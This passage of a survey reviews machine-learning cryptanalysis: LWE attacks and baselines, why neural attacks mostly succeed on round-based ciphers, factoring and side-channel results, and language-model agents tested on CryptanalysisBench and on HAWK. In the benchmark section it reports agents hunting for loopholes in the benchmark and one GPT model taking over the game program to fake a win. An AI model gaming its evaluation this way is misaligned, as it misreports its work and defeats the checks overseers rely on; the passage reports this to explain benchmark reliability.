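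Pulles and Vié (2025) wrote the program described in *Accelerating the Primal Hybrid Attack against Sparse LWE using GPUs*. They note that the Lattice Estimator already predicted that hybrid attacks could break very sparse secrets with modest resources, but that no efficient public implementation existed. Karenin and colleagues then used the program on the benchmark's problems.

| Length and modulus | Weight | Guess and Verify: recovered | GPU hours | Cool and Cruel: recovered | GPU hours |
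|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, 12 bits | 11 | 5 of 6 | 6 | 2 of 10 | 26 |
| 512, 28 bits | 20 | 4 of 5 | 23 | 3 of 10 | 51 |
| 512, 28 bits | 25 | 5 of 5 | 164 | 1 of 10 | 10,752 |
| 1,024, 26 bits | 11 | 5 of 5 | 10 | 1 of 10 | 102 |
| 1,024, 29 bits | 9 | 5 of 5 | 10 | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| 1,024, 29 bits | 10 | 5 of 5 | 43 | 0 of 10 | none succeeded |

In the first row, Guess and Verify needed at most six hours on one server with one GPU, while Cool and Cruel took at least 28.1 hours on 161 processor cores and 256 GPUs. Guess and Verify also recovered secrets of weight 12 in that setting, where Cool and Cruel had reached at most weight 11.

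Some of the advantage comes from better equipment. The server in the first row had an Nvidia H100, a much newer GPU than the V100s in the benchmark. For the 28-bit problems, however, the researchers used RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are about as old as the V100, and still needed fewer GPU hours. Their lattice reduction software was also roughly ten times faster than Cool and Cruel's, and SALSA could benefit from it too. But the GPU hours for Cool and Cruel leave out lattice reduction and are the lowest that Wenger and colleagues reported, while those for Guess and Verify include lattice reduction and are averages.

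SALSA compares even less well with Guess and Verify. At Kyber's length and modulus, SALSA used about 90,000 processor hours and 2,000 GPU hours to recover one secret in ten at weight 9. Guess and Verify recovered most secrets at weight 11 with at most 523 processor hours and 6 GPU hours. Differences between GPU generations are far too small to explain this gap.

This baseline may improve further. According to Pulles and Vié, some hybrid attacks that should be faster in theory still lack an implementation.

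### Regression in place of a network

*NoMod*, from 2025, raises the question of whether a neural network is needed to learn from SALSA's reduced data. It also starts with lattice reduction, but then fits an ordinary linear formula. After reduction, many of the sums no longer wrap around the modulus, so those examples satisfy b = ⟨a, s⟩ + error without modular arithmetic. The attack treats the others as corrupted data.

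It does this with robust regression, which reduces the influence of examples that fit badly. Under the loss function it uses, Tukey's biweight, an example that misses by r has a weight of

(1 − (r/c)²)²

as long as r is smaller than a cutoff c, and no weight beyond that. An example that misses by half the cutoff counts for 56 percent of a perfect one. The fitted coefficients are estimates of the secret's entries, so the attacker only has to round them.

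On 16 processors, this simple method matched or beat much of SALSA's earlier work. At n = 350 with a 32-bit modulus, it recovered a secret with 175 ones in 17.5 hours, while PICANTE's highest weight was 60. At n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus, it reached weight 31 and VERDE reached 33. VERDE did clearly better at n = 350 with a 27-bit modulus, reaching weight 36 against 28, but it used about 1.1 million processor hours on lattice reduction alone, while *NoMod* used 640 hours in total.

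These results suggest that, after lattice reduction, statistical methods that long predate deep learning could have replaced much of what the network did in the earlier SALSA attacks. The results do not cover the latest version of SALSA, which can handle more modular wraparound than earlier versions.

*NoMod* also has a baseline problem, because meet in the middle would be a fairer comparison than lattice reduction. At Kyber's length and modulus, *NoMod* recovered a secret of weight 6 in 40 hours. The paper presents results like this as well beyond the reach of classical lattice reduction, because the standard attack would need an estimated 2^105.7 operations. But a secret with six non-zero entries splits into two halves with three each. With four possible non-zero values per entry, there are only about 1.4 billion such halves, few enough for a large computer to store.

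### The latest SALSA results

Three researchers worked on both the benchmark and the SALSA paper of April 2026, which appeared almost a year after Karenin and colleagues first posted theirs. Alfarano and colleagues conclude that their methods "outperform non-ML strategies at comparable budgets and Hamming weights". The only non-ML strategy in their results table is Cool and Cruel. They do not cite Karenin and colleagues or the 2023 slides.

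Even that comparison is mixed. SALSA beat Cool and Cruel by 14 to 12 at n = 256 with a 12-bit modulus, and the two tied at n = 512 with a 28-bit modulus. With a 41-bit modulus, SALSA led by 75 to 60. However, each SALSA network trained for days while Cool and Cruel's search took minutes, so the two did not use comparable computing time.

Alfarano and colleagues argue that their problems are hard by calculating how long it would take to try every secret. At n = 256 and weight 14, this would require 10^22 attempts. Lattice attacks are a more demanding test, and the estimates in *NoMod* give an idea of how much computation they need. For n = 256 with a 20-bit modulus, the standard attack would need about 2^45.7 operations at weight 33, or about eight hours on one 2.1 GHz core at one operation per cycle. The number of operations should not rise much at higher weights, since the estimates for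 a 23-bit modulus rise only from 2^41.6 at weight 31 to 2^41.8 at weight 104.

SALSA reached weight 65 in the 20-bit setting with four million reduced examples, which by the paper's figures take about 400,000 processor hours to produce. The BKZ timings showed that converting operations to hours is unreliable, but even if the lattice attack took a thousand times longer than calculated, it would still use only about one-fiftieth as much processor time.

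With a 12-bit modulus, the standard attack is impractical. It would take an estimated 2^65 operations or so for secrets of weight 7 and 8, or more than 500 years on one core, so a classical attacker would need a hybrid attack. Karenin and colleagues tested Guess and Verify on the benchmark's structured problems, where the secrets have 512 entries, while SALSA reached weight 14 on plain LWE, where they have 256. Because the problems differ, these results cannot show which attack is better with a 12-bit modulus. Within SALSA's recent work, a comparison with Guess and Verify would be most informative in this setting.

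### The distance to deployed schemes

The smallest standardised version of Kyber, called ML-KEM-512, has the same length and modulus as the benchmark's first setting, so the main difference is the weight of the secret. Each of its 512 entries is the sum of three random bits minus the sum of three others. The two sums are equal in 20 of the 64 possible cases, which makes the entry zero. The expected number of non-zero entries is therefore

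512 × (1 − 20/64) = 352

The highest weight any of these attacks has recovered at this length and modulus is 12 non-zero entries. The weight of a real secret typically falls within about 10 above or below its average, and the chance of a properly working key generator producing a weight of 12 or less is below one in 10^230. The benchmark draws its non-zero entries from the slightly narrower distribution used in larger versions of Kyber, which would give an average weight of 320 without the artificial limit.

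Higher recovered weights come from problems made easier by larger moduli. SALSA's record of 75 at n = 512 used a 41-bit modulus, while Kyber uses a 12-bit one. *NoMod* even recovered a dense secret at n = 350, but with a 32-bit modulus. A recovered weight is therefore evidence of progress towards breaking a real scheme only if the secret's length and the modulus also match that scheme's.

Security guidelines for homomorphic encryption allow a modulus of up to 26 bits at n = 1,024 when the secret's entries are −1, 0 and 1. If all three values are equally likely, about 683 entries are non-zero, but the attacks have only recovered secrets with up to 11 non-zero entries in this setting. They do better on the benchmark because its 50-bit modulus is far above the limit.

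Schemes that deliberately use sparse secrets are closer to being within reach of attacks. Wenger and colleagues cite a proposal with 64 non-zero entries out of 16,384, and others use as few as 22. Guess and Verify has recovered secrets with 25 non-zero entries, but only at a length of 512, so the schemes with the sparsest secrets depend on their much greater length for protection. *An Improved Hybrid Dual Attack on LWE with Sparse Secrets* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a new classical attack to homomorphic encryption. Pulles and Vié write that hybrid attacks that use meet-in-the-middle rely on several unproven assumptions, which have led to some incorrect security estimates. They suggest that tests on small problems might have caught those errors.

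## Why successes are rare outside block ciphers

In their 2023 paper on LPN, Jiang and colleagues remarked that neural networks had rarely outperformed conventional algorithms in cryptanalysis, and that most exceptions were attacks on block ciphers. Of the three examples they cited, only Gohr's attack on Speck is an independent success that has held up. Another is Benamira and colleagues' study of how Gohr's networks work. The third, from 2012, is probably the work on DES whose results *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) could not reproduce.

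The remark still holds for trained networks in 2026. Networks have recovered many LWE secrets since it was made, but classical attacks have needed less computation in nearly every setting where a comparison is possible. Jeong, Park and Moon write in *Scalable Neural Cryptanalysis of Block Ciphers in Federated Attack Environments* (2026) that attacks on public-key systems still rely mainly on traditional analysis. The remark no longer holds for language-model agents, since those tested by Fluri and colleagues also broke public-key schemes.

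Four things could explain why neural attacks rarely succeed outside block ciphers. Training data may be harder to get for other problems, a partly right answer to them may be useless, classical algorithms may use exact algebra that training does not find, or researchers may simply have made less effort.

### Who produces the training data

Gohr could generate as many training pairs as he liked and use the trained network against any key, whereas in LPN and LWE every label depends on the one secret under attack. Other targets resemble one of these two cases. Shafran and colleagues describe both kinds of data as labelled inputs, which hides the difference.

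| Target | Source of the labelled examples | Would a successful network work on new keys? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext pairs from few-round Speck | the attacker, under keys of their own | yes |
| A block cipher treated as a black box | the victim, under one unknown key | no |
| LPN and LWE | the victim, with one unknown secret | no |
| Factoring | the attacker, by multiplying primes | yes |
| Elliptic-curve keys | the attacker, by generating key pairs | yes |
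| Hash functions | the attacker, by hashing messages | yes |

Networks do badly on block ciphers when the key is fixed and unknown, as we would expect if data access were the main reason. In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who knows nothing about a cipher's design and trains a network to imitate it from plaintexts and ciphertexts under one key. Each ciphertext bit is then an unknown function of some number m of plaintext bits, with 2^m possible inputs. If that function were random, the known values would reveal nothing about the missing ones, so no method could do better than guessing. Bellini and colleagues conjecture that networks are also limited to guessing whenever they have not seen every input.

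After two rounds of AES, each output bit depends on 32 of the 128 input bits, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The attacker also doesn't know which 32 bits matter, and in the experiments the amount of training needed grew exponentially with the number of irrelevant bits. As of 2022, no network had fully imitated even two rounds of AES, but the networks in *NeuralCPA* reliably told two messages apart after two rounds by comparing chosen pairs.

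This test changes the task as well as the data access, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data access. Imitating a cipher means predicting every output bit, while a distinguisher answers one yes-or-no question. The conjecture is also too broad if it covers every function. A parity on m bits, for example, is not random, and networks have learned 20-bit parities without seeing all inputs free of noise.

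Jeong and colleagues trained networks under a fixed key on five ciphers, two of them teaching versions of DES and AES with 16-bit blocks. Spreading the training over as many as 32 servers gave nearly the same accuracy as using one. The attacks worked on the small ciphers and on versions with few rounds but failed on AES-128. A 16-bit block has only 65,536 possible values, so an attacker who could collect them all could use a lookup table instead of a network. Bellini and Rossi similarly found that earlier successes of this kind were limited to historical ciphers, simplified ciphers and ciphers that conventional attacks had already broken.

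More data has not solved the problem for LPN. In one of their settings, Jiang and colleagues gave the network an unlimited supply of fresh samples. It found a 30-bit secret in 139 seconds at a noise rate of 0.4 and in 1,576 seconds at 0.49, but no run succeeded within three hours at 0.495 or 0.498. On LWE, Stevens and colleagues needed fewer examples for a new secret when they first trained on known ones, but their record results did not come from that method.

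### Factoring with unlimited examples

Factoring, the problem behind RSA, is a better test because the attacker can generate training data with very little computation. The attacker multiplies two random primes p and q, gives a network the product n, and uses the primes as the answer.

Early attempts to factor integers with neural networks used small numbers. *Discrete Denoising Diffusion Approach to Integer Factorization* (Freivalds, Ozoliņš and Bārzdiņš, 2023) cites one in which a network factored 37 percent of 20-bit numbers, or 90 percent when a brute-force search corrected up to four wrong bits. The network introduced in the paper factored some numbers of up to 56 bits.

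In the largest study, Google DeepMind's *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search*, O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models that start with all the bits of p and q hidden, then guess, hide and revise them over many steps. The table gives the share of 1,024 test numbers that the models factored.

| Maximum length of each factor | Parameters | 1,024 steps | 16,384 steps |
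|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 325 million | 64.6% | 87.6% |
| 20 bits | 325 million | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 bits | 12 billion | 0% | 0% |

Dividing by each odd number in turn always finds a 15-bit factor within 16,384 divisions. The network took that many steps, each requiring far more computation than a division, and failed on one number in eight.

None of the test products had appeared in training, but their prime factors had. There are only 3,512 primes below 2^15, so each appeared in many training products. In tests with factors of 15 to 18 bits, each extra bit required about twice as much training to reach the same loss, and the number of primes also nearly doubles with each bit. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the result as "a kind of learned brute force search". If training kept doubling with each bit, the 1,024-bit factors of a standard RSA key would require about 2^1004 times as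 much training as 20-bit factors.

The paper also reports factoring a 68-bit number, which would be a record for a trained network. The researchers used Coppersmith's method, a classical lattice technique that recovers a whole factor from roughly its first half, so the network had to get only the first 18 of the factor's 34 bits right. It made one attempt at each of 15,523 numbers and succeeded once.

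That success is weak evidence of learning. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated the success rate of an attacker who picks p at random from the possible range and divides n by it to get q. Such an attacker would average 0.62 successes in the same test, and so would succeed at least once about 46 percent of the time.

The network got at least ten leading bits of a factor right for 189 numbers, while the random method would average 152. Beyond the fourth bit, it had about a 50% chance of getting each additional bit right. The first few bits give the rough size of a factor, and a guess of the right size is useful even when it is wrong. The later bits gave the network almost nothing to learn from.

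Unlimited data and reusable networks are therefore not enough for success. Access to data is known to differ between these problems, and obtaining it is a real burden for attackers on LPN and LWE, but this difference can't explain in general why successes are rare outside block ciphers.

### Credit for a partly right answer

When a cipher has few rounds, an imperfect answer can still be useful. The pattern that Gohr's network detected weakened gradually over several rounds, and his key search could use guesses with a few wrong bits. For a parity, a nearly correct guess is useless. LWE is in between, because an attacker can miss some entries of the secret but not those that make the sum wrap around.

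Making a problem smaller does not make nearly correct guesses more useful. Factoring and LPN come in every size, so researchers can raise the difficulty one bit at a time. But a nearly correct guess at the secret is no more useful for a 20-bit parity than for a 128-bit one. The 20-bit problem is easier only because there are fewer secrets to try.

The difficulty of attacking a cipher rises unevenly with the number of rounds. Fluri and colleagues report that the best known attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Even so, removing a round leaves an attacker something to measure, which a network needs.

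If partial credit explains the networks' success, they should also succeed on other designs built from rounds. In *Machine Learning Assisted Differential Distinguishers For Lightweight Ciphers*, Baksi, Breier and colleagues applied Gohr's idea to several permutations, which scramble a block without a key and are used to build hash functions and ciphers. Their networks recognised the output of eight of Gimli's 24 rounds in three forms, including its hash function. They also recognised the output of three of Ascon's 12 rounds and four rounds of Chaskey, and a network with three layers was enough.

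The successes therefore seem to be confined to designs built from rounds, which include more than block ciphers. Those on hash functions have another limit. Baksi and colleagues built distinguishers, which don't find a message with a given hash or two messages with the same hash.

Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, tried the harder task of finding a message from its hash. A network proposes a message, a program hashes it, and the loss measures how far the result is from the target. The network can't be trained with ordinary bits, because a tiny change to a weight either leaves the proposed message unchanged or flips a whole bit, so the loss changes in jumps and has no useful slope.

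Goncharov's solution was to let bits take any value between 0 and 1 and to replace XOR with

a ⊕ b = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

This agrees with ordinary XOR when a and b are 0 or 1. For values in between, it follows from the formula that

1 − 2(a ⊕ b) = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

Each XOR therefore multiplies the distances from one half, just as adding LPN samples multiplies their margins over chance. Combining 20 bits with the value 0.9 gives about 0.494, which carries very little information about any of them.

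In a test on 20 of SHA-1's 80 rounds, changing one message bit from 0 to 10^−12 turned an output bit into 0.5. The gradient was nonzero again, but the information disappeared within a few rounds. Goncharov tried the method on MD5, SHA-1, SHA-256 and SHA-3 with few rounds. He does not consider it an attack, because it had little or no accuracy with more rounds.

Networks have done no better against stream ciphers, which produce a long string of bits to XOR with a message. The networks in *NeuralCPA* beat chance on only three of ChaCha20's 20 rounds. *Neural Stringology Based Cryptanalysis of EChaCha20* (2026) tested a variant of that cipher by training a classifier on patterns in 50,000 output strings of 65,536 bits each. Such a test can show that the output differs from random data but does not recover a key.

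Theorems establish that partial credit matters for learning parities, by showing how little a nearly correct answer contributes to the gradient. Measurements on ciphers with few rounds are consistent with the same explanation. Applying it to factoring is an interpretation, which the results on individual bits support, but nobody has proved that gradient training can learn nothing about the factors beyond their size.

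### Exact algebra

The best factoring algorithms don't try to guess the bits of p and q. They look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 91, dividing 10² = 100 by 91 leaves 9, which is 3². So 91 divides

10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3) = 7 × 13

and the factors appear at once. The number field sieve, the best classical method for large numbers, develops this idea much further. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the record for RSA numbers as 896 bits. Every step is exact, and a pair of squares that almost matches is worthless.

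A network might fail on factoring because the problem is hard for everyone, so it is useful to test networks on a problem with an easy algebraic solution. *Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) did this with discrete logarithms. In a group, a set with an operation for combining its elements, the discrete logarithm of an element is how many copies of a known starting element must be combined to produce it.

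Modulo 11, adding seven copies of 2 gives 3, because 7 × 2 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 3. Euclid's algorithm makes it quick to find the number of copies, whatever the size of the modulus. Here it computes 6, the number that undoes multiplication by 2 modulo 11, and 6 × 3 = 18 leaves a remainder of 7.

Takhanov and colleagues trained a network to predict only whether the answer was odd or even. They used 3,500 of 5,000 examples for training and made 2,000 passes over them. The network became less likely to succeed as the numbers grew longer. They also extended the gradient bound for parities to this problem and proved that the gradient is almost the same for nearly every starting element. In their measurements, the differences between gradients shrank faster than the bound requires.

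Euclid's algorithm can be translated into a small network that solves this problem, but training does not produce that network. Networks can therefore fail at a problem even when they could represent an efficient method for solving it, so their failure is poor evidence that the problem is hard.

The theorem also covers elliptic curves, which many websites use for key exchange and signatures. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point

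Q = d × G

where G is a public point and the multiplication means adding G to itself d times in the curve's own form of addition. In this case, however, no efficient classical method is known. The best general ones take about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, or 2^128 for a 256-bit curve.

In *Mage*, Erickson (2025) trained a transformer with 784 million parameters to predict private keys from public ones on such a curve. On a fixed set of 100,000 key pairs, it predicted 99 percent of the training bytes correctly after 14 passes. It had memorised the keys, and on new pairs it scored only 0.42 percent, close to the 0.39 percent expected from guessing one of 256 values. When Erickson replaced the fixed set with 35 million fresh pairs, the loss did not improve.

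The network's failure to learn anything from 35 million examples was almost inevitable on a full-size curve and reveals little about the cause. It might have learned something on a 20-bit curve, though an attacker could also list every key on a curve that small. The theorem is stronger evidence, but it averages over all starting points, whereas the point G on a real curve is fixed and public. The theorem does not rule out a network whose initial weights suit G, although nobody knows how to construct one.

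Takhanov and colleagues showed that gradient training can miss a simple algebraic method. It is less certain whether the same weakness explains why networks do no better than search at factoring. Exact algebra clearly explains why classical factoring methods are so much better, but that is a separate question.

### Learning from devices

Networks do help to recover keys when the attacker can measure a device. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes, and a side-channel attack uses these variations to learn secrets. The attacker can record measurements from a similar device with known keys, train a network on them, and use the network on measurements from the target.

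Elliptic-curve signatures show how little an attacker may need. As *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) explains, the signer uses a new secret number k for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where s depends on k, the private key d and the message's hash h. An attacker who learns k for one signature can calculate

d = r⁻¹(s · k − h) mod n

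where n is now the number of points that G generates and r⁻¹ is the number that undoes multiplication by r. For example, if n = 13, r = 4, s = 3, h = 2 and k = 3, then s · k − h = 7. Multiplying by 4 is undone by multiplying by 10, and 10 × 7 = 70 leaves 5, so the private key is 5. If measurements reveal only part of k, lattice methods can combine partial values from several signatures.

The system in that study successfully attacked four hardened hardware implementations of elliptic-curve signatures. The same design also worked on a protected implementation of AES, without manual adjustment for each target. Erickson's network had to compute d from Q, which is the hard problem that protects the key. The side-channel network avoids that problem by reading information about k from the power measurements, which a formula then uses to recover d. Its success is therefore not evidence about the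 strength of elliptic curves.

Researchers have used networks in other physical attacks too. Jeong and colleagues cite work that recovered AES keys from electromagnetic measurements of Bluetooth devices at different distances. *Deep Learning-Assisted Improved Differential Fault Attacks on Lightweight Stream Ciphers* (2026) applies learning to fault attacks, in which the attacker makes a device miscalculate and studies the faulty output.

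Side-channel attackers have both advantages that Gohr had when attacking Speck. They can produce labelled data on their own device, and a measurement is useful even if it reveals a secret value only roughly. Because both advantages are present, we can't tell from these attacks which matters more.

A physical unclonable function is a circuit that identifies a chip by tiny manufacturing differences. In one common type, two electrical pulses race through 64 stages. A 64-bit input, called the challenge, determines whether the pulses swap paths at each stage, and the output bit records which pulse arrives first. Every chip responds differently, so an attacker has to collect training examples from the target chip and cannot reuse the trained model on another. Attacks on learning parity with noise (LPN) have the same disadvantage.

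A model can still learn to predict these circuits. In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (2010), Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, equivalent to a network with a single unit, on simulated circuits of this type. With 18,050 examples and 0.6 seconds of computation, it correctly predicted 99.9 percent of new responses. The total delay is the sum of a small contribution from each stage, so a model that estimates most of these contributions roughly right predicts most responses correctly.

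Designers tried to prevent this by XORing the outputs of several such circuits. Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000 examples and almost four minutes to reach 99 percent accuracy with four circuits, and 200,000 examples and 31 hours with six. The XOR makes an accurate model of one circuit much less useful until the models of the others are also accurate, which makes the problem more like learning a parity.

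Networks fail at factoring, even with unlimited data, and the problem offers almost no partial credit. A very simple model succeeds against these circuits, where the data comes from a single target but there is plenty of partial credit. Two cases don't prove a general rule, but they suggest that partial credit matters more than access to data.

### Cost and research attention

Researchers may also have found more successes on block ciphers because they looked harder there. Gohr's first experiments take little computation to repeat, which helps explain why so many researchers followed him. The latest LWE attack needed far more computation, and the LPN experiments have had little follow-up.

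A lack of research attention cannot explain every failure. The LWE work has had years of effort and large amounts of computing power, and the factoring study used a 12-billion-parameter model. More computation helped O'Donoghue and colleagues at a fixed problem size, but the amount required doubled with each additional bit.

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* infers from a lack of published successes at CRYPTO and EUROCRYPT that cryptographers don't yet consider AI viable for attacking algorithms. The premise is wrong, since Gohr presented his attack at CRYPTO in 2019. Even if no successes had been published there, that could mean researchers had tried and failed or that they had not tried.

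The effect of attention therefore remains a conjecture, most plausible for elliptic curves. Erickson tested one full-size curve with one type of network, whereas O'Donoghue and colleagues varied factor length, model size and the amount of training, so only their factoring study could measure how quickly the problem became harder.

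## Language-model agents that do cryptanalysis

A language-model agent works from a scheme's design and code rather than samples of its output, so the limits on gradient training do not restrict it. A network trained on random samples cannot feasibly learn a noiseless parity on 128 bits, but an agent only has to recognise the problem and write a few lines of Gaussian elimination. If a cipher is secure, however, no efficient method can break it, including an agent's.

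### CryptanalysisBench

Fluri and colleagues published CryptanalysisBench in July 2026 to measure how well these agents do. Of its 191 targets, 183 come from four competitions held by the US standards institute NIST, in which cryptographers submit designs and try to break one another's. These 183 are 15 block ciphers, 50 hash functions, 55 lightweight schemes that both encrypt and authenticate messages, and 63 post-quantum schemes, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The other eight include Speck32/64, the old cipher FEAL-4 and a Korean signature scheme called AIMer.

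The first group of targets consists of 49 schemes with a known attack that is fast enough to run. The second contains 142 schemes, and the researchers found published practical attacks on only four of them. Agents attack each of these at full strength and in three weakened versions. A separate challenge set contains seven well-known ciphers, including AES and Speck, each with the highest number of rounds that any published attack reaches. Those attacks would all take more than 2^60 operations, so the set is meant for future models.

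To break a scheme, an agent has to win a security game, a formal contest that defines what counts as a break. The agent might have to recover a key, forge a message or find two inputs with the same hash. It works in a sealed container with the scheme's code, while another container holds the secrets and answers only the requests that the game permits. The agent submits a program, which the benchmark runs against fresh secrets, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing. In games that require telling two cases apart, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 780 attempts.

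Each agent had two hours, eight processor cores and 20 GB of memory, and its program then had another two hours to run. The researchers ran every task twice and counted a scheme as broken if either run succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Targets | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
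| Second group, easy version | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Second group, medium version | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Second group, hard version | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Second group, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Some of the breaks in the first row have little to do with cryptanalysis because they exploited mistakes in the submitted code. The rest, about 78 percent of each model's breaks, exploited the design. Mythos 5 had 33 such breaks out of 42.

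Older models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the 49 schemes, and Sonnet 4.5 broke nine, all of which every stronger model also broke, but Opus 4.6 broke 30.

### How the agents fail

The five models mostly found the same weaknesses but differed in whether they could write working programs to exploit them. On most of the unsolved tasks in the first group, the agent found the right flaw, and often named the right attack, before it ran out of time.

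A common mistake was choosing too hard a goal, such as recovering the whole key when a forgery would have won the game. Another was handing the equations to a general-purpose solver that never finished. On 18-round Simon, Opus 4.8 repeatedly concluded that it should use differential or meet-in-the-middle cryptanalysis, but went back to the solver each time.

When an agent decided a scheme was secure, it often spent the remaining time looking for loopholes in the benchmark. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that runs the games and faked a win, which the benchmark accepted. The reliability of automatic checking therefore depends on how well the secrets are protected from the agent.

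None of the five models broke SIKE, the signature scheme WalnutDSA, or Compact-LWE within two hours. SIKE had reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition before two mathematicians broke it completely. People had used lattice reduction to break Compact-LWE, which is based on a variant of LWE. A comparison that included older Claude models lists only SIKE and WalnutDSA as unsolved, which implies that one of the older models broke Compact-LWE.

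Fluri and colleagues then gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task. It broke 47 of the 49 schemes, including WalnutDSA after 3.5 hours and SIKE after 8.9. In the second group, it succeeded on 57 tasks that it had previously failed, and on about 49 of them it had already found the weakness in the shorter run. It spent the extra time mainly on writing, debugging and running attacks.

With more time, Mythos 5 also failed 12 of the 119 tasks in that group that it had solved in two hours. More time should not make a task harder, so roughly a tenth of those earlier successes probably depended on luck. Small differences between models in the table may also be due to chance.

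### Breaks at full strength

Across the five models, 14 schemes from the second group fell at full strength. All of them are candidates that NIST did not select. For one, DAGS, people already knew a practical attack, but it was too slow for the first group. The researchers sorted the breaks by where the fault lay:

- Two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, have a flaw in the design.
- LIMA and DAGS have specifications that leave out something important, so a programmer can follow them exactly and still produce insecure code.
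- The other ten have bugs in the submitted code, which a correct implementation would not share.

SpoC is an authenticated encryption scheme from NIST's lightweight competition. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that an attacker can recover its full 128-bit key after two queries. The flaw is in how the scheme handles an empty message, not in its scrambling step. Earlier published attacks worked only on versions with fewer steps, or on a smaller variant, where they needed large amounts of data.

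KINDI is a post-quantum scheme for agreeing on a shared key. Many such schemes guard against tampering by re-encrypting the decrypted message and comparing the result with the ciphertext received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time and published a proof that the scheme was secure without it. Mythos 5 found that the proof relies on a false statement and recovered the secret key from how a device responds to altered ciphertexts.

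Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of either flaw. Finding them required no new mathematics. NIST had eliminated both schemes, and few people may have looked at them closely since. The results are stronger evidence that agents can cheaply review neglected designs than that they can break well-studied ones.

Success on the weakened versions fell quickly as the schemes got stronger. Mythos 5 broke 38 of the easy versions by genuine cryptanalysis but only about eight of the hard ones, including a weakened Speck. The other models broke about one hard version each. Every model also had eight or nine wins that came from faults in the weakening process. For most schemes, the researchers had asked Opus 4.8 to propose the weaker settings, and some of its changes introduced flaws unrelated to the original design.

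### Recall or reasoning

Nearly every attack in the first group is old and public, so the models' training data may have included it. The Claude models immediately identified FEAL-4 and referred to the known attack on it. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did not mention that attack and instead broke the cipher by solving a system of equations.

AIMer provides a cleaner test because every tested model's training data ended by January 2026, before Alex Biryukov, Pablo García Fernández and Aleksei Udovenko published an efficient attack on AIMer's core function that May. The attack applies when someone misuses the function by combining one secret with many public values. Each public value gives the attacker more equations, so the task is harder with fewer values.

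The published paper contains two methods. The simpler one needs about 109 values. The stronger one, which is the paper's main contribution, works with 15 values in about an hour and with 11 in about 33 hours. Fluri and colleagues tested six models at five levels of difficulty:

| Public values available | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| about 256 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 |
| 150 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
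| 25 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 |
| 15 | none |
| 11 | none |

No model found the stronger method, the idea that made the research publishable. However, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cut the number of values the simpler method needs to about 24. They did some original work to get there, because they used a trick that is not in the paper and so can't have remembered it from there.

The table also shows that single runs are noisy. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 values but failed with 256, even though an attacker given 256 can ignore the extra ones.

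In another test, Fluri and colleagues placed a document describing the known attack in the agent's working directory. Opus 4.8 rose from 36 breaks to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40 and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The agents never opened the document on nearly half of the tasks they solved in this test. The document helped mainly by pointing them towards an easier goal, but it sometimes hurt. Without it, Sonnet 5 had forged signatures for the scheme pqsigrm within seconds, but after reading it, Sonnet 5 attempted the published key recovery and did not finish.

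Even complete knowledge of an attack did not guarantee a break. Memorisation may still inflate the scores in the first group, but how much cannot be determined from the agents' records. In one run, Mythos 5 wrote that the scheme had known attacks and that it had to work from first principles.

### What a benchmark misses

CryptanalysisBench counts failures as well as successes, so it measures how often an agent succeeds under fixed conditions. But it can only score attacks that finish within hours. An agent that made the best attack on seven rounds of AES a thousand times faster would get no credit, because the attack would still be far too slow to run. The results exclude GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the tests.

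Case reports can cover slow attacks and projects that take weeks. They come mostly from the companies that build the models, which choose what to publish and rarely list the targets their models failed to break. A case report can show that a model did something once, but not how often it would succeed on similar problems. How much the model contributed depends on what people already knew and how much they helped.

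### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures and two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength.

HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of working out how to rotate one lattice to match another. Researchers had already proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a lattice could exploit it. They did not know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently. The model found one, used it to design a faster search, and wrote a program to check that the attack worked.

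The expected work to find the key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Designers could restore the security by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

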